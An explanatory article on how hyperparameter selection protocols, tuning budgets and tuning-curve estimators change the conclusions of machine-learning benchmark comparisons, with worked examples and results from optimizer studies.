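# Choosing hyperparameters on validation data and reporting test error: how the selection protocol changes benchmark conclusions

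## What the standard protocol does and what its number means

Machine-learning researchers use benchmarks to compare model designs, or *architectures*. One example is the transformer, which relates every part of its input to every other part. Another is the message-passing network, which works on graphs by letting each node combine information from its neighbours. Researchers train each architecture on the same data, measure its error on examples that it did not see in training, and publish a table with a row for each architecture and a column for each task. Before training, they must fix a number of settings, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes at each update. They try several settings for each architecture, keep one by some rule, and report its error. The *selection protocol* is the whole rule for getting from many trained models to one reported number per architecture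 and task. Changing the protocol changes the table, sometimes including which architecture ranks first.

### Training, validation and test data

A model contains *parameters*, numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the model's predictions fit the *training set*, a collection of examples with known answers. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that someone chooses before training and that the algorithm does not change. The step size just mentioned, known as the learning rate, is a hyperparameter, and the number of layers in a neural network can be one too. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, makes the same distinction between values that a fitting algorithm derives from data and "meta-parameters" that the analyst selects. A *configuration* is one complete choice of hyperparameters for one architecture.

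Choosing hyperparameters on the training set does not work, as a simple example in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) shows. K nearest neighbours labels a new example by majority vote among the K training examples closest to it, and K is the hyperparameter. When K is 1 and the method is scored on its own training data, each example's nearest neighbour is itself, so the error is zero however badly the method does on new data. Choosing K by training error would therefore always select 1.

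The remedy is to keep some examples out of training as a *validation set*. Researchers train every candidate on the training set, measure its error on the validation set, and keep the candidate with the lowest error. If K is fixed in advance, its validation error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data, meaning that it is right on average, but the validation error of the winning K is too low on average. Seldin calls this "one of the most conceptually difficult points about validation" and offers an analogy with archers. A coach asks each archer for a single shot and sends the one with the best shot to the competition. If the line-up contains enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by accident and be chosen. Similarly, the candidate with the lowest validation error is partly good and partly lucky on those particular examples, so its score is too optimistic.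 This is called *selection bias*, and researchers avoid it by measuring the winner again on a *test set* of examples that had no part in the choice.

A common division, and the one in University College Cork's *Model Selection* slides, is to shuffle the examples and put 60% in the training set, 20% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. (Shuffling is the wrong thing to do when the order carries information. For data that arrive over time, Seldin suggests training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones.)

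Training also introduces randomness. A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines the parameters' starting values, the order in which training visits the examples and, in networks that use dropout, which units are switched off at each step. Training the same configuration with two different seeds produces slightly different models with slightly different errors.

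### From many trained models to one table entry

For one task, the standard protocol goes like this:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. For each architecture, draw up a list of configurations and train a model with each of them on the training set.
3. Measure the validation error of every trained model. For each architecture, keep the configuration with the lowest.
4. Measure the test error of that one configuration, once.
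5. Enter the test error in the table, in the architecture's row and the task's column.

Between steps 3 and 4, many researchers retrain the winning configuration on the combined training and validation data so that it learns from more examples. The Cork slides include this step, and *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) describes it as customary.

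In symbols, let $V(a,\lambda)$ and $T(a,\lambda)$ be the validation and test error of architecture $a$ with configuration $\lambda$, and let $\Lambda_a$ be the configurations tried for $a$. The protocol picks

$$\hat\lambda_a = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda_a} V(a,\lambda)$$

and the table entry is $T(a,\hat\lambda_a)$. The test errors of the other configurations never enter, and there is no need to compute them.

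Each architecture gets its own search because good settings for one are often bad settings for another. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of its guide to tuning neural networks, treats the learning rate as a "nuisance" hyperparameter for this reason. To find out whether a deeper network beats a shallower one, a researcher has to tune the learning rate separately at each depth. If both networks share a value that happens to suit the shallow one, the result partly reflects how well that value fits each network.

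Published work does follow the recipe, with local variations. In *A Random Rule Model*, a 2026 paper of that title, the researchers split their data 50 times, found the learning rate with the lowest average validation error over the 50 splits, and reported the average test error at that learning rate after retraining on each full training set. Wei, Wang and Ling (2026), in *ProtocolMatch*, forecast the behaviour of small chains of interacting quantum spins with four architectures. They tried two learning rates for each and chose the learning rate and the training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) by validation error alone. Part of their results, in mean squared error:

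| Architecture | Two spins | Four spins | Six spins |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.088 |
| PatchTST (attention over patches) | 0.667 | 0.124 | 0.088 |
| Causal Transformer | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.079 |
| Low-rank linear model | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.077 |

Each number is an average over three independently generated datasets, with three training seeds on each. The LSTM has the lowest error on two and four spins. The linear model has the lowest error on six spins, by a small margin.

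### What the entry measures

The 0.025 depends on the LSTM and on everything Wei and colleagues did to produce a trained one, including which two learning rates they chose to try.

Bouthillier and colleagues make this precise. Write $S$ for the training and validation data together, $\mathrm{HOpt}(S)$ for the configuration that a hyperparameter search returns on those data, and $\mathrm{Opt}(S,\lambda)$ for the model that training produces with configuration $\lambda$. The complete pipeline is then

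$$\mathcal{P}(S) = \mathrm{Opt}\big(S, \mathrm{HOpt}(S)\big)$$

and a benchmark score is one noisy measurement of how well $\mathcal{P}$ does. It is noisy because the data are a sample, because $\mathrm{Opt}$ depends on seeds, and because $\mathrm{HOpt}$ has arbitrary choices of its own, whether a program or a person runs the search. Give two researchers the same architecture and data but different searches, and they have two pipelines and will generally report two numbers.

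Results can depend a good deal on who tunes the hyperparameters. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) had 31 participants with different amounts of experience tune the same architecture. Experience correlated strongly with final performance, and experienced participants also needed fewer resources on average to find better solutions. So when researchers tune their own new architecture with care and an older one in an afternoon, part of the reported gap may come from the difference in tuning.

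Some benchmarks deal with this by specifying the search in their rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which compares training methods by speed, has each entrant submit a search space (the hyperparameter values that a search may try) and allows 20 configurations from it on each task. The organisers repeat the search five times and take the median score, to simulate five practitioners tuning the method independently. In effect, each entrant submits $\mathcal{P}$, including the search.

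Others report more than one pipeline per model. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical data in tables, has separate Default and Tuned entries for most of its models, and on some datasets the Tuned entry has the worse test result. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) separates a "tuned" rule, which deploys the model with the best validation score, from a "tuned and ensembled" rule, which uses the validation data to combine several trained models into one predictor. The same trained models can have different test errors under the two rules, so neither error is a property of the architecture alone.

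*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) goes furthest, arguing that an algorithm without a method for choosing its hyperparameters "remains incomplete". It studies models that must work on data from a different source than their training data. No validation set resembles the test set in that setting, so it is far from obvious how to choose hyperparameters. The argument seems right well beyond domain generalization, because there is no single number to report until someone specifies the selection rule.

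### Choosing a configuration and choosing an architecture

The protocol uses validation data to choose a configuration for each architecture. Once the results table is complete, someone usually chooses between architectures by picking the one with the lowest test error, so this second choice uses the test set.

Seldin gives an example of how easily this happens. A researcher tunes K nearest neighbours on validation data, measures its test error and is unhappy with it. The researcher then tunes a neural network on the same validation data, finds that its test error is lower and chooses it. Although every step looks proper, the network's test error is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the network may have had the lower error partly through a lucky draw of test examples. In Seldin's words, "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it", and the researcher used the test set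 as a second validation set.

If the test set played no part in choosing an architecture's configuration, the trained model's test error is an unbiased estimate of its future error. But quoting the lowest test error in the table as the error to expect in future is optimistic. This bias is usually small with two architectures and a large test set, and it grows with the number of architectures compared.

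How much this matters depends on what the table is for. A benchmark ranks models on the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives the recipe as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part and ranking on the test part. A reader who wants the order of the architectures can use the table as it stands, though Camacho warns that a metric with enough decimal places always produces a "perceived" winner. Someone who has to deploy one model and promise an error rate should choose the architecture on non-test data too. *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025), a physics paper, did so. It trained three architectures on half of its training and validation data, compared them on the other half, and retrained the winner on all of it before using the test set. Over ten repetitions of this procedure, the same metric picked different architectures,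 so choosing on non-test data removes the bias but doesn't make the choice reliable.

The researcher decides where to draw the line between the two levels. In Google's guide, one experiment may compare activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside each unit of a network), while another may treat the activation function as a nuisance hyperparameter to tune. Similarly, depth is part of the architecture if a table compares "the five-layer network" with "the six-layer network", but part of the search if the table has a single row for "the network".

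### Two architectures, three configurations each

Suppose a researcher trains architectures A and B with three hyperparameter configurations each and records the validation and test errors of all six models.

| Model | Validation error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| A2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| A3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| B1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| B2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| B3 | 8.5 | 7.7 |

The standard protocol selects A2 and B1, which have the lowest validation errors in their groups, and reports their test errors. A *test-tuned* comparison instead selects A3 and B3, which have the lowest test errors. Averaging the test errors of all the configurations involves no selection.

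| Rule | A | B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select by validation error | 8.3 | 8.0 | B |
| Select by test error | 7.4 | 7.7 | A |
| Average all configurations | 8.1 | 8.2 | A |

Every row of this second table uses the same six models, with no retraining, but the order of A and B changes with the rule. Wei and colleagues call this a *ranking reversal*, which they define as a pair of protocols where one architecture has the lower error under the first and the higher error under the second.

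Selecting by validation error is the right rule for a reader who plans to run the same search, keep the configuration with the lowest validation error, and use it on new data. The test errors of 8.3 and 8.0 estimate the error that reader will get. On this evidence B is the better choice, though by a small margin.

Selecting by test error gives the lowest test error that any model in the search reached. For A, that is A3's 7.4, so the search contained a model that did very well on these test examples. Selecting by validation error would have missed A3, which had only the second-best validation error in its group. It would take fresh data to tell whether A3 is really the best model or was lucky on this test set.

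The difference between what the search contained and what the protocol picked is the *selection gap*: 0.9 points for A (8.3 against 7.4) and 0.3 for B (8.0 against 7.7). Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measure the same quantity in accuracy. They point out that it can never be negative, since the test-tuned rule takes the best test score from the very pool that the validation-tuned rule picks from. Test-tuning therefore flatters both architectures, and what reverses the order here is that it flatters A by 0.6 points more, twice B's lead of 0.3. If the two gaps were equal, B would stay ahead. (Across the 36,000 models that Fregonara and colleagues trained, rankings barely changed when they test-tuned every model.)

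Tuning some models on test data and others on validation data is worse than using either protocol for all of them. If A is tuned on test data and B on validation data, A leads by 0.6 points; if the protocols are swapped, B leads by 0.6. A mixture is at least defensible when it favours the competitor, as in *A Random Rule Model*, where one rival model kept a learning rate informed by test results while the others had theirs chosen on validation data.

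The example also shows the difference between the two levels of selection. Someone who must deploy a single model and won't use test data to choose it would compare the best validation errors, 7.4 for A2 and 7.6 for B1, deploy A2, and report its test error of 8.3. Deploying B1 for its lower test error of 8.0 would also be reasonable, since test errors are evidence about the two models too. But B1 would then have been chosen for its test error, so an unbiased estimate of its error would need new examples.

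Averaging suits a reader who will not tune and will, in effect, pick one of the three configurations at random. It favors architectures that are hard to misconfigure. The average also depends heavily on which configurations the researcher included. Suppose A's search had a fourth configuration, with a learning rate so high that the model has 12% error on both validation and test data. A's validation-selected error would still be 8.3% and its test-selected error 7.4%, but its average would rise from 8.1% to 9.1%, and B, at 8.2%, would then be ahead by almost a point.

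## Setting search spaces and tuning budgets for each architecture

In the example above, the researcher trained three configurations each of A and B. Suppose they had tried thirty of A and still only three of B. The researcher keeps only the best score from each search, and the best of thirty tries is usually better than the best of three. A's entry would probably improve even though the architecture is the same.

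A larger *tuning budget* (the number of configurations, or the amount of compute, that a search may use) can raise an architecture's best validation accuracy even when the architecture is no better. For example, a table might list the same architecture under two names, with validation accuracy uniformly distributed between 70% and 80% across randomly chosen configurations. The best of $n$ tries then averages $70 + 10n/(n+1)$ percent, which is 78.0% for four tries and 79.5% for nineteen. The entry with nineteen tries leads by 1.5 points on average, and it would still lead by half a point if it were a full point worse at every configuration.

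The range of values searched matters as well as the number of trials. If an architecture trains well only at learning rates above 0.001 and its search space ends at 0.0005, a thousand trials won't include a good configuration. People who have just designed an architecture tend to know which settings work well for it, but they may have to guess for the architectures they compare it with.

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) points out that unequal tuning budgets are harmless when the architecture with the smaller budget wins, because giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. If the architecture with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the architecture, the budget or both.

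*AMUSE* (2026), which introduces a new optimizer, tries more configurations of a competing method than of its own, which is the safer direction for an imbalance. (An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Optimizers have their own hyperparameters, so comparing them raises the same tuning problem as comparing architectures, and much of the best evidence on tuning comes from optimizer comparisons.) The researchers tried 34 configurations of their own method and 60 of Muon, the existing optimizer they built on, and they started Muon's search from the best configuration in an earlier benchmark. For AdamW, another rival, they reused that benchmark's settings without a new search, so the comparison with AdamW lacks the same protection.

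### What "matched" can mean

Matching the budgets sounds like the obvious repair, but there are several things one could match, and they favour different architectures.

Giving every architecture the same number of trials is the easiest budget to arrange, but it favours architectures that need more compute to train, because it ignores how much compute each trial uses. In one *Show Your Work* experiment, a training run of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a run of a convolutional neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. At those speeds, fifty trials take 78 seconds for logistic regression and more than half an hour for the convolutional network. Equal trials also favour architectures with few hyperparameters, because fifty random configurations cover a two-dimensional search space far better than a ten-dimensional one.

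Equal running time would give logistic regression 25 trials for every one the network gets. This budget suits someone with a fixed number of hours, but it makes the result depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written. The time limit must also be enforced, and some comparisons of automated machine-learning systems have not enforced theirs.

Matching compute by counting arithmetic operations makes the comparison independent of hardware, but the count can be a poor guide to training time. Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) measured both for the optimizer SOAP on an image-generating network in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*. Compared with AdamW, SOAP added 0.3% to the operations in each training step and 190% to the time, because it does many small matrix calculations that use a graphics card inefficiently.

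Searching the same ranges for every architecture favours those whose best settings fall inside them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that the best weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at each step) was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. A shared range that stops at 0.3 would look fair but exclude Lion's best value.

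It makes more sense to ask whether each range is wide enough for the architecture that uses it. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* by comparing how often a trial had some hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range, among all trials and among the best tenth. If the best trials are near an edge more often, the range is probably too narrow. The median difference across their algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, and the largest was 4.8. Bolatov and colleagues widened a range and searched again when the selected value was on its edge, though ten of their final selections were still on an edge.

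When people call a comparison fair, many of them probably mean that each model received equal human effort, but nobody has a good way to measure that. *Show Your Work* points out that other people's years of experience may have already narrowed the sensible hyperparameter ranges for a popular model. A new model has no such history.

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, respond by making prior knowledge part of the method. They define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, from which a random search draws. The method's designer should publish both. A method that needs precise settings will then do badly at small budgets unless its distribution makes those settings likely to be drawn. They tested this on nine tasks in vision, language and regression, using distributions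 they calibrated themselves because the designers had supplied none. Adam (AdamW's predecessor) with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets, although well-tuned versions of plain gradient descent reached the top score on some tasks.

How to match tuning between architectures depends on the reader's purpose. A practitioner with limited time and hardware needs a comparison at equal tuning time. A researcher who wants to know which architecture can perform better needs both searches to be long and wide enough that more tuning no longer helps. Reporting results at many budgets serves both.

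### The tuning curve

A *tuning curve*, also called expected validation performance, plots the expected best validation score against the tuning budget. *Show Your Work* describes how to estimate the whole curve from completed trials.

The method assumes random search, which draws each configuration independently from the same distribution. Let $V$ be the validation accuracy of one such draw and $V^*_n$ the best of $n$ draws. The best is at most $v$ exactly when every draw is at most $v$, and since the draws are independent,

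$$P(V^*_n \le v) = P(V \le v)^n.$$

The probability that the best equals $v$ is the probability that it is at most $v$ minus the probability that it is below $v$. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding up gives the expected best:

$$E[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big].$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researcher replaces $P(V \le v)$ with the fraction of observed trials that scored at most $v$.

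Suppose five random trials of a simple model scored 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 on validation data, and five trials of a complex one scored 60, 70, 80, 84 and 86. With a budget of one trial, the expected best score is the average, which is 80.0 for the simple model and 76.0 for the complex one. With two trials, the chance that the complex model's best score is exactly 80 is $(3/5)^2 - (2/5)^2 = 0.20$. The chances for 60, 70, 84 and 86 are 0.04, 0.12, 0.28 and 0.36, so its expected best score is 81.3, compared with 80.8 for the simple model.

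| Trials | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| 5 | 81.6 | 84.9 |

The simple model is the better choice for someone who will try one configuration, and the complex model is better for someone who will try three. A table that reported only the best of five configurations would not show this.

In one of the first applications of the method, the 2019 team trained logistic regression and the convolutional network to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below about 10 trials, and the network did better with larger budgets. The best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

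They also revisited whether to freeze ELMo, a language model whose internal representations other models can take as input, or continue training it with the rest of the model. Earlier work had found freezing better. With the budget measured in search time, the team reached the same conclusion for budgets between about six hours and a day. With less than two hours, it was better to leave ELMo out and use older word vectors that need less computation. With ten days, it was best to continue training ELMo.

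The curve extends only to the number of trials actually run. It doesn't apply directly to search methods that choose each configuration based on earlier results, because those draws aren't independent. Its values are validation scores, so they contain the selection bias described earlier.

### How far to trust an estimated curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is too low on average whenever the budget exceeds one trial and the scores vary. Using the observed fractions amounts to drawing $n$ scores from the recorded ones with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice, and a repeat can't raise the maximum. A real search makes a fresh draw each time.

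The repair is to average the maximum over all sets of $n$ different trials. Put the $B$ recorded scores in increasing order and call them $s_1, \dots, s_B$. The score $s_j$ is the best in a set when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $j-1$ scores below it, so its share of the sets is

$$w_j = \binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{B}{n},$$

and the unbiased estimate is the weighted sum $w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_B s_B$. In the example with two trials there are ten pairs, and the estimates become 81.0 for the simple model and 82.6 for the complex one. The complex model's lead grows from 0.5 points to 1.6, because missing its best scores costs it more.

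Tang and colleagues also simulated searches for two document classifiers, a small feed-forward network and an LSTM, for which they knew the true curves. With 25 recorded trials, the original estimator on average ranked the feed-forward network above the LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, where the LSTM was actually better. They also tested the usual way of estimating uncertainty, resampling the recorded trials many times. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by a budget of 20 trials.

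When the budget equals the number of recorded trials, the unbiased formula has only one set of trials to use, so its estimate is the best score seen (82 and 86 in the example) and rests on a single run. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators on bias and variance. The unbiased one had the highest variance and led to the wrong choice between two models more often than the biased ones did. A plausible reason is that a downward bias affects both curves and partly cancels in a comparison, while luck in the best run does not.

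For someone deciding between two architectures, the choice of estimator matters less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew different samples of 25 trials for the same two document classifiers. Whether the LSTM ever beat the feed-forward network depended on the sample, and results varied much less between estimators than between samples.

They propose a band that contains the entire curve with a stated probability. They start with a pair of bounds on $F(y)$, the probability that one random trial scores at most $y$, which hold for all $y$ at once. Because $P(V^*_k \le y) = F(y)^k$, raising both bounds to the power $k$ bounds the distribution of the best of $k$ trials, which in turn gives bounds on the median best score. If scores vary continuously, a 95% band contains the true median curve exactly 95% of the time, whatever the shape of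 the distribution.

The bands are often wide because the upper part of any tuning curve depends on a handful of lucky or well-placed configurations. For example, the median of the best of ten trials is the score that a single trial falls below with probability $0.5^{1/10}$, or about 93%. In a record of 48 trials, that is the score of the fourth-best run.

Lourie and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb for comparing two curves. The evidence is weak if, for a substantial part of the curve, one band excludes the other's central estimate, fair if each band excludes the other's central estimate, and strong if the bands don't overlap. They applied it to the language models DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3 with 48 trials and 80% bands, and found strong evidence for DeBERTaV3 at every budget. They also compared tuning the number of training epochs (passes over the data) with leaving it at its default of three.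 Once they counted the extra compute, they found weak evidence that the default was better, which suggests that adding a hyperparameter to a search can use more compute than the improvement justifies.

### When two search spaces give opposite answers

A tuning curve can be accurate and still mislead because it depends on the chosen search space. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show this with a well-known comparison of optimizers for an image classifier. They first repeated the original design, which searched a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter against its error gradient, had higher test accuracy than Adam. When they also tuned Adam's $\epsilon$ setting, the difference disappeared.

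Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, plus $\epsilon$. The default $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. When $\epsilon$ is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, so Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). The second search space allowed such large values, and the team found the best results at the high end, settling on values between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$.

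The first experiment is the relevant one for a practitioner who will not tune $\epsilon$, and the second is relevant to claims about Adam's best performance. Statistical tests would not have exposed the problem, because each experiment's results were clear when considered separately.

Cooper and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement. They imagine a demon that can run any searches it likes within a time budget $t$ and show the researcher a selection of the results. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe at $t$ if the demon cannot lead the researcher to conclude from one selection that J beats K and from another that it doesn't. They prove that a sufficiently sceptical procedure can always meet this requirement. However, such a procedure often yields no conclusion.

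Their practical proposal is a *defended random search*. The researcher runs $K \times R$ random trials, splits them into $R$ groups of $K$, draws a conclusion from each group separately and accepts it only if all the groups agree. The guarantee needs a limit on how different the permitted search distributions can be: none may give any configuration more than $e^\gamma$ times the probability that another does. Then it is enough that

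$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

The required number of groups grows only with the square root of the demon's time, but it also includes a factor of $e^{\gamma K/2}$. This factor is about 148 for $\gamma = 1$ and groups of ten, so the strict version quickly requires a lot of compute.

A relaxed version of the procedure used 200 trials per optimizer. It drew 11 trials at random, took their majority verdict, repeated this 10,000 times, and accepted a conclusion only if a large enough share of the majority verdicts agreed. In 79% of the repetitions, the verdict was that SGD did not beat Adam, so the procedure accepted that conclusion with a threshold of 75% and reached no conclusion with a threshold of 80%.

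That seems a sensible verdict on two methods that perform almost equally. But the defence covers only the distributions that someone has allowed, and here the team had already moved the range for $\epsilon$ to where Adam did well. Repeating a search from the same space guards against lucky draws, but deciding whether the space is reasonable still takes an argument about the method and its users.

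### Measurements from optimizer comparisons

Since 2025, several groups have run large tuning studies of optimizers for language models, where AdamW has long been the default. Wen and colleagues tuned each of eleven optimizers separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping a change if it lowered validation loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.

They found that a common AdamW baseline, with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, was badly under-tuned. On a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, meaning that it reached the same loss with half the data. Several new optimizers had claimed speedups of about that size over AdamW. Against the tuned version no optimizer exceeded 1.4 times, and on models of 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was about 1.1 times. (Retuned baselines have changed published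 rankings of graph networks and forecasting models too.)

The 1.1 figure may partly reflect how the team chose hyperparameters for the largest models. They predicted good values from a formula fitted to smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full sweep for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, that would explain part of Muon's shrinking advantage.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) studied the same question at a similar scale in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the benchmark whose settings the *AMUSE* team reused. They trained 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU hours. On their largest dense models, with 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both variations on AdamW. Wen and colleagues found instead that Muon and other optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole beat MARS.

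The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Semenov and colleagues are both careful and involve far more tuning than an ordinary paper, but they disagree about which optimizer is best. Wen and colleagues think most of the difference comes from batch size, the amount of text processed in each step. AdEMAMix and MARS average out noise, which is worst in small batches. By Wen's account, the heavily tuned small-model runs by Semenov and colleagues used at most about 0.1 million tokens (word pieces) per batch, while Wen's runs used at least 0.4 million. At the larger scale, where the batch sizes were closer, Wen's group searched higher learning rates and gave Muon a separate rate for one group of parameters. This explanation comes from one side of the disagreement, but a reader of the final ranking would not see any of these choices about the search space and training setup.

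Researchers must also choose how long each trial runs. Semenov and colleagues tuned at one training length and reused the settings for longer runs. When they retuned for a run eight times as long, a widely used AdamW setting performed poorly, and two other optimizers closed some of the gap to AdEMAMix. Short trials save compute but favor configurations that do well early in training.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measures how the definition of a "matched" comparison changes the result. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers, giving each optimizer 23 candidate configurations per task. They then trained the selected configurations with five seeds, starting both optimizers from the same initial parameters for each seed, and did not use the test set until all choices were final.

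| Comparison (validation loss averaged over the run) | Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal data | Muon lower by 3.3% and 4.5% | Muon lower by 17.0% and 22.4% |
| Equal training time | AdamW better by 7.0% and 3.4% | Muon better by 19.7% and 22.3% |

Muon also had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. But its update step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW, so it processed less than half as much data per second. On the language models, that was enough to give AdamW the lower loss at equal training time. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation on one graphics card, and they caution that faster code or larger models could move the break-even point.

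They also measured the effect of running fewer trials. They shuffled each set of 23 candidates 10,000 times and calculated the *regret*, which is how much worse the best of the first few candidates is than the best of all 23 for the same optimizer.

| Candidates tried | AdamW regret | Muon regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With a single random candidate, Muon's average regret is about six points higher than AdamW's. If that difference applied to the language models, it would outweigh Muon's 3% to 4% advantage there, and a person with one trial would do slightly better with AdamW even at equal data. With five trials, Muon would be ahead again. This estimate is rough because the regret depends on the candidate pools, which the researchers extended in stages to include some extreme values. A pool with fewer bad candidates would give a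 smaller penalty for trying only one.

Bolatov and colleagues tuned seven optimizers for diffusion models, which generate text, molecules or images by learning to reverse a corruption process. Each optimizer got 100 trials on two tasks and 50 on two others. Each trial ran for a fifth of the full training length, and the winning configurations were then retrained in full with three seeds. On two of the four tasks, no optimizer reliably beat tuned AdamW. On a third, generating molecules, the best rival reached a perplexity of 2.066 against AdamW's 2.072, where lower is better. The gap was large only on news text, where Muon reached 61.6 and AdamW 68.2, but those models were still far from fully trained.

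The ranking of the optimizers also changed from task to task, with SOAP coming second, first, fifth and fourth. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, ranged from −0.14 to 0.71 across pairs of tasks. Equal and fairly generous tuning did not produce a general winner, and a comparison on any one of these tasks would have been of little use for predicting the results on the others.

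### Rankings that settle later than scores

In the largest of these studies, Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 control policies, programs that choose actions for a robot or a game player, from recorded behaviour. They covered ten learning algorithms and 114 datasets, with up to 200 trials for each algorithm on each dataset, and used nearly a million hours of graphics-card time. On 49 datasets they could also compare their tuned models with the original implementations at published or recommended settings. The algorithm IQL performed worse than BCQ at those settings but better after tuning.

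The results of all 200 trials made it possible to check what conclusions a smaller search would have led to. On continuous-control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to approach the ranking from the full search. On the Atari games, the ranking settled within about 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

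The continuous-control rankings were probably slow to settle because the strongest algorithms finished close together, so a late gain too small to notice on a plot of scores was enough to swap two of them. This is a problem for comparisons because researchers usually stop searching when the score stops improving. By then the search has found a good configuration of that algorithm, but the order of two algorithms may still change.

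Omi's group recommends 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. In their experiments, scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So early in a search, researchers usually learn more from trying another configuration than from running another seed, but that advantage disappears among the best configurations.

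Researchers who have kept the results of individual random trials can check whether their tuning budget was large enough without training more models. They can draw a random half of each architecture's trials, pick the best trial from each half, record which architecture is ahead, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the order often changes, the budget was too small to show which architecture is better.

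## Choosing the winning configuration on validation data

A longer search is more likely to find a good configuration, but it is also more likely to select one whose validation score is high partly by chance. This happens even when nobody looks at the test set early. The size of the effect depends mainly on how many configurations are compared and how noisy their validation scores are.

### The best of K equal candidates

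Suppose a researcher tries $K$ configurations with the same true accuracy. Each validation accuracy equals that true accuracy plus noise, because the validation set is a finite sample. Assume the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The researcher keeps the highest score, which exceeds the true accuracy by the largest of the $K$ noise terms, $M_K$.

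As with the tuning curve, the largest term is at most $x$ exactly when all of them are. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable and $\varphi$ its density, then $P(M_K \le x) = \Phi(x/\sigma)^K$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over that density gives

$$E[M_K] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz.$$

A computer evaluates the integral easily. There is also an upper bound that needs no integral. For any $t > 0$,

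$$e^{t E[M_K]} \le E\big[e^{t M_K}\big] \le K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, and each of the $K$ terms in that sum has mean $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M_K] \le \ln K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

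| Candidates | Expected optimism of the best score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 2.80σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

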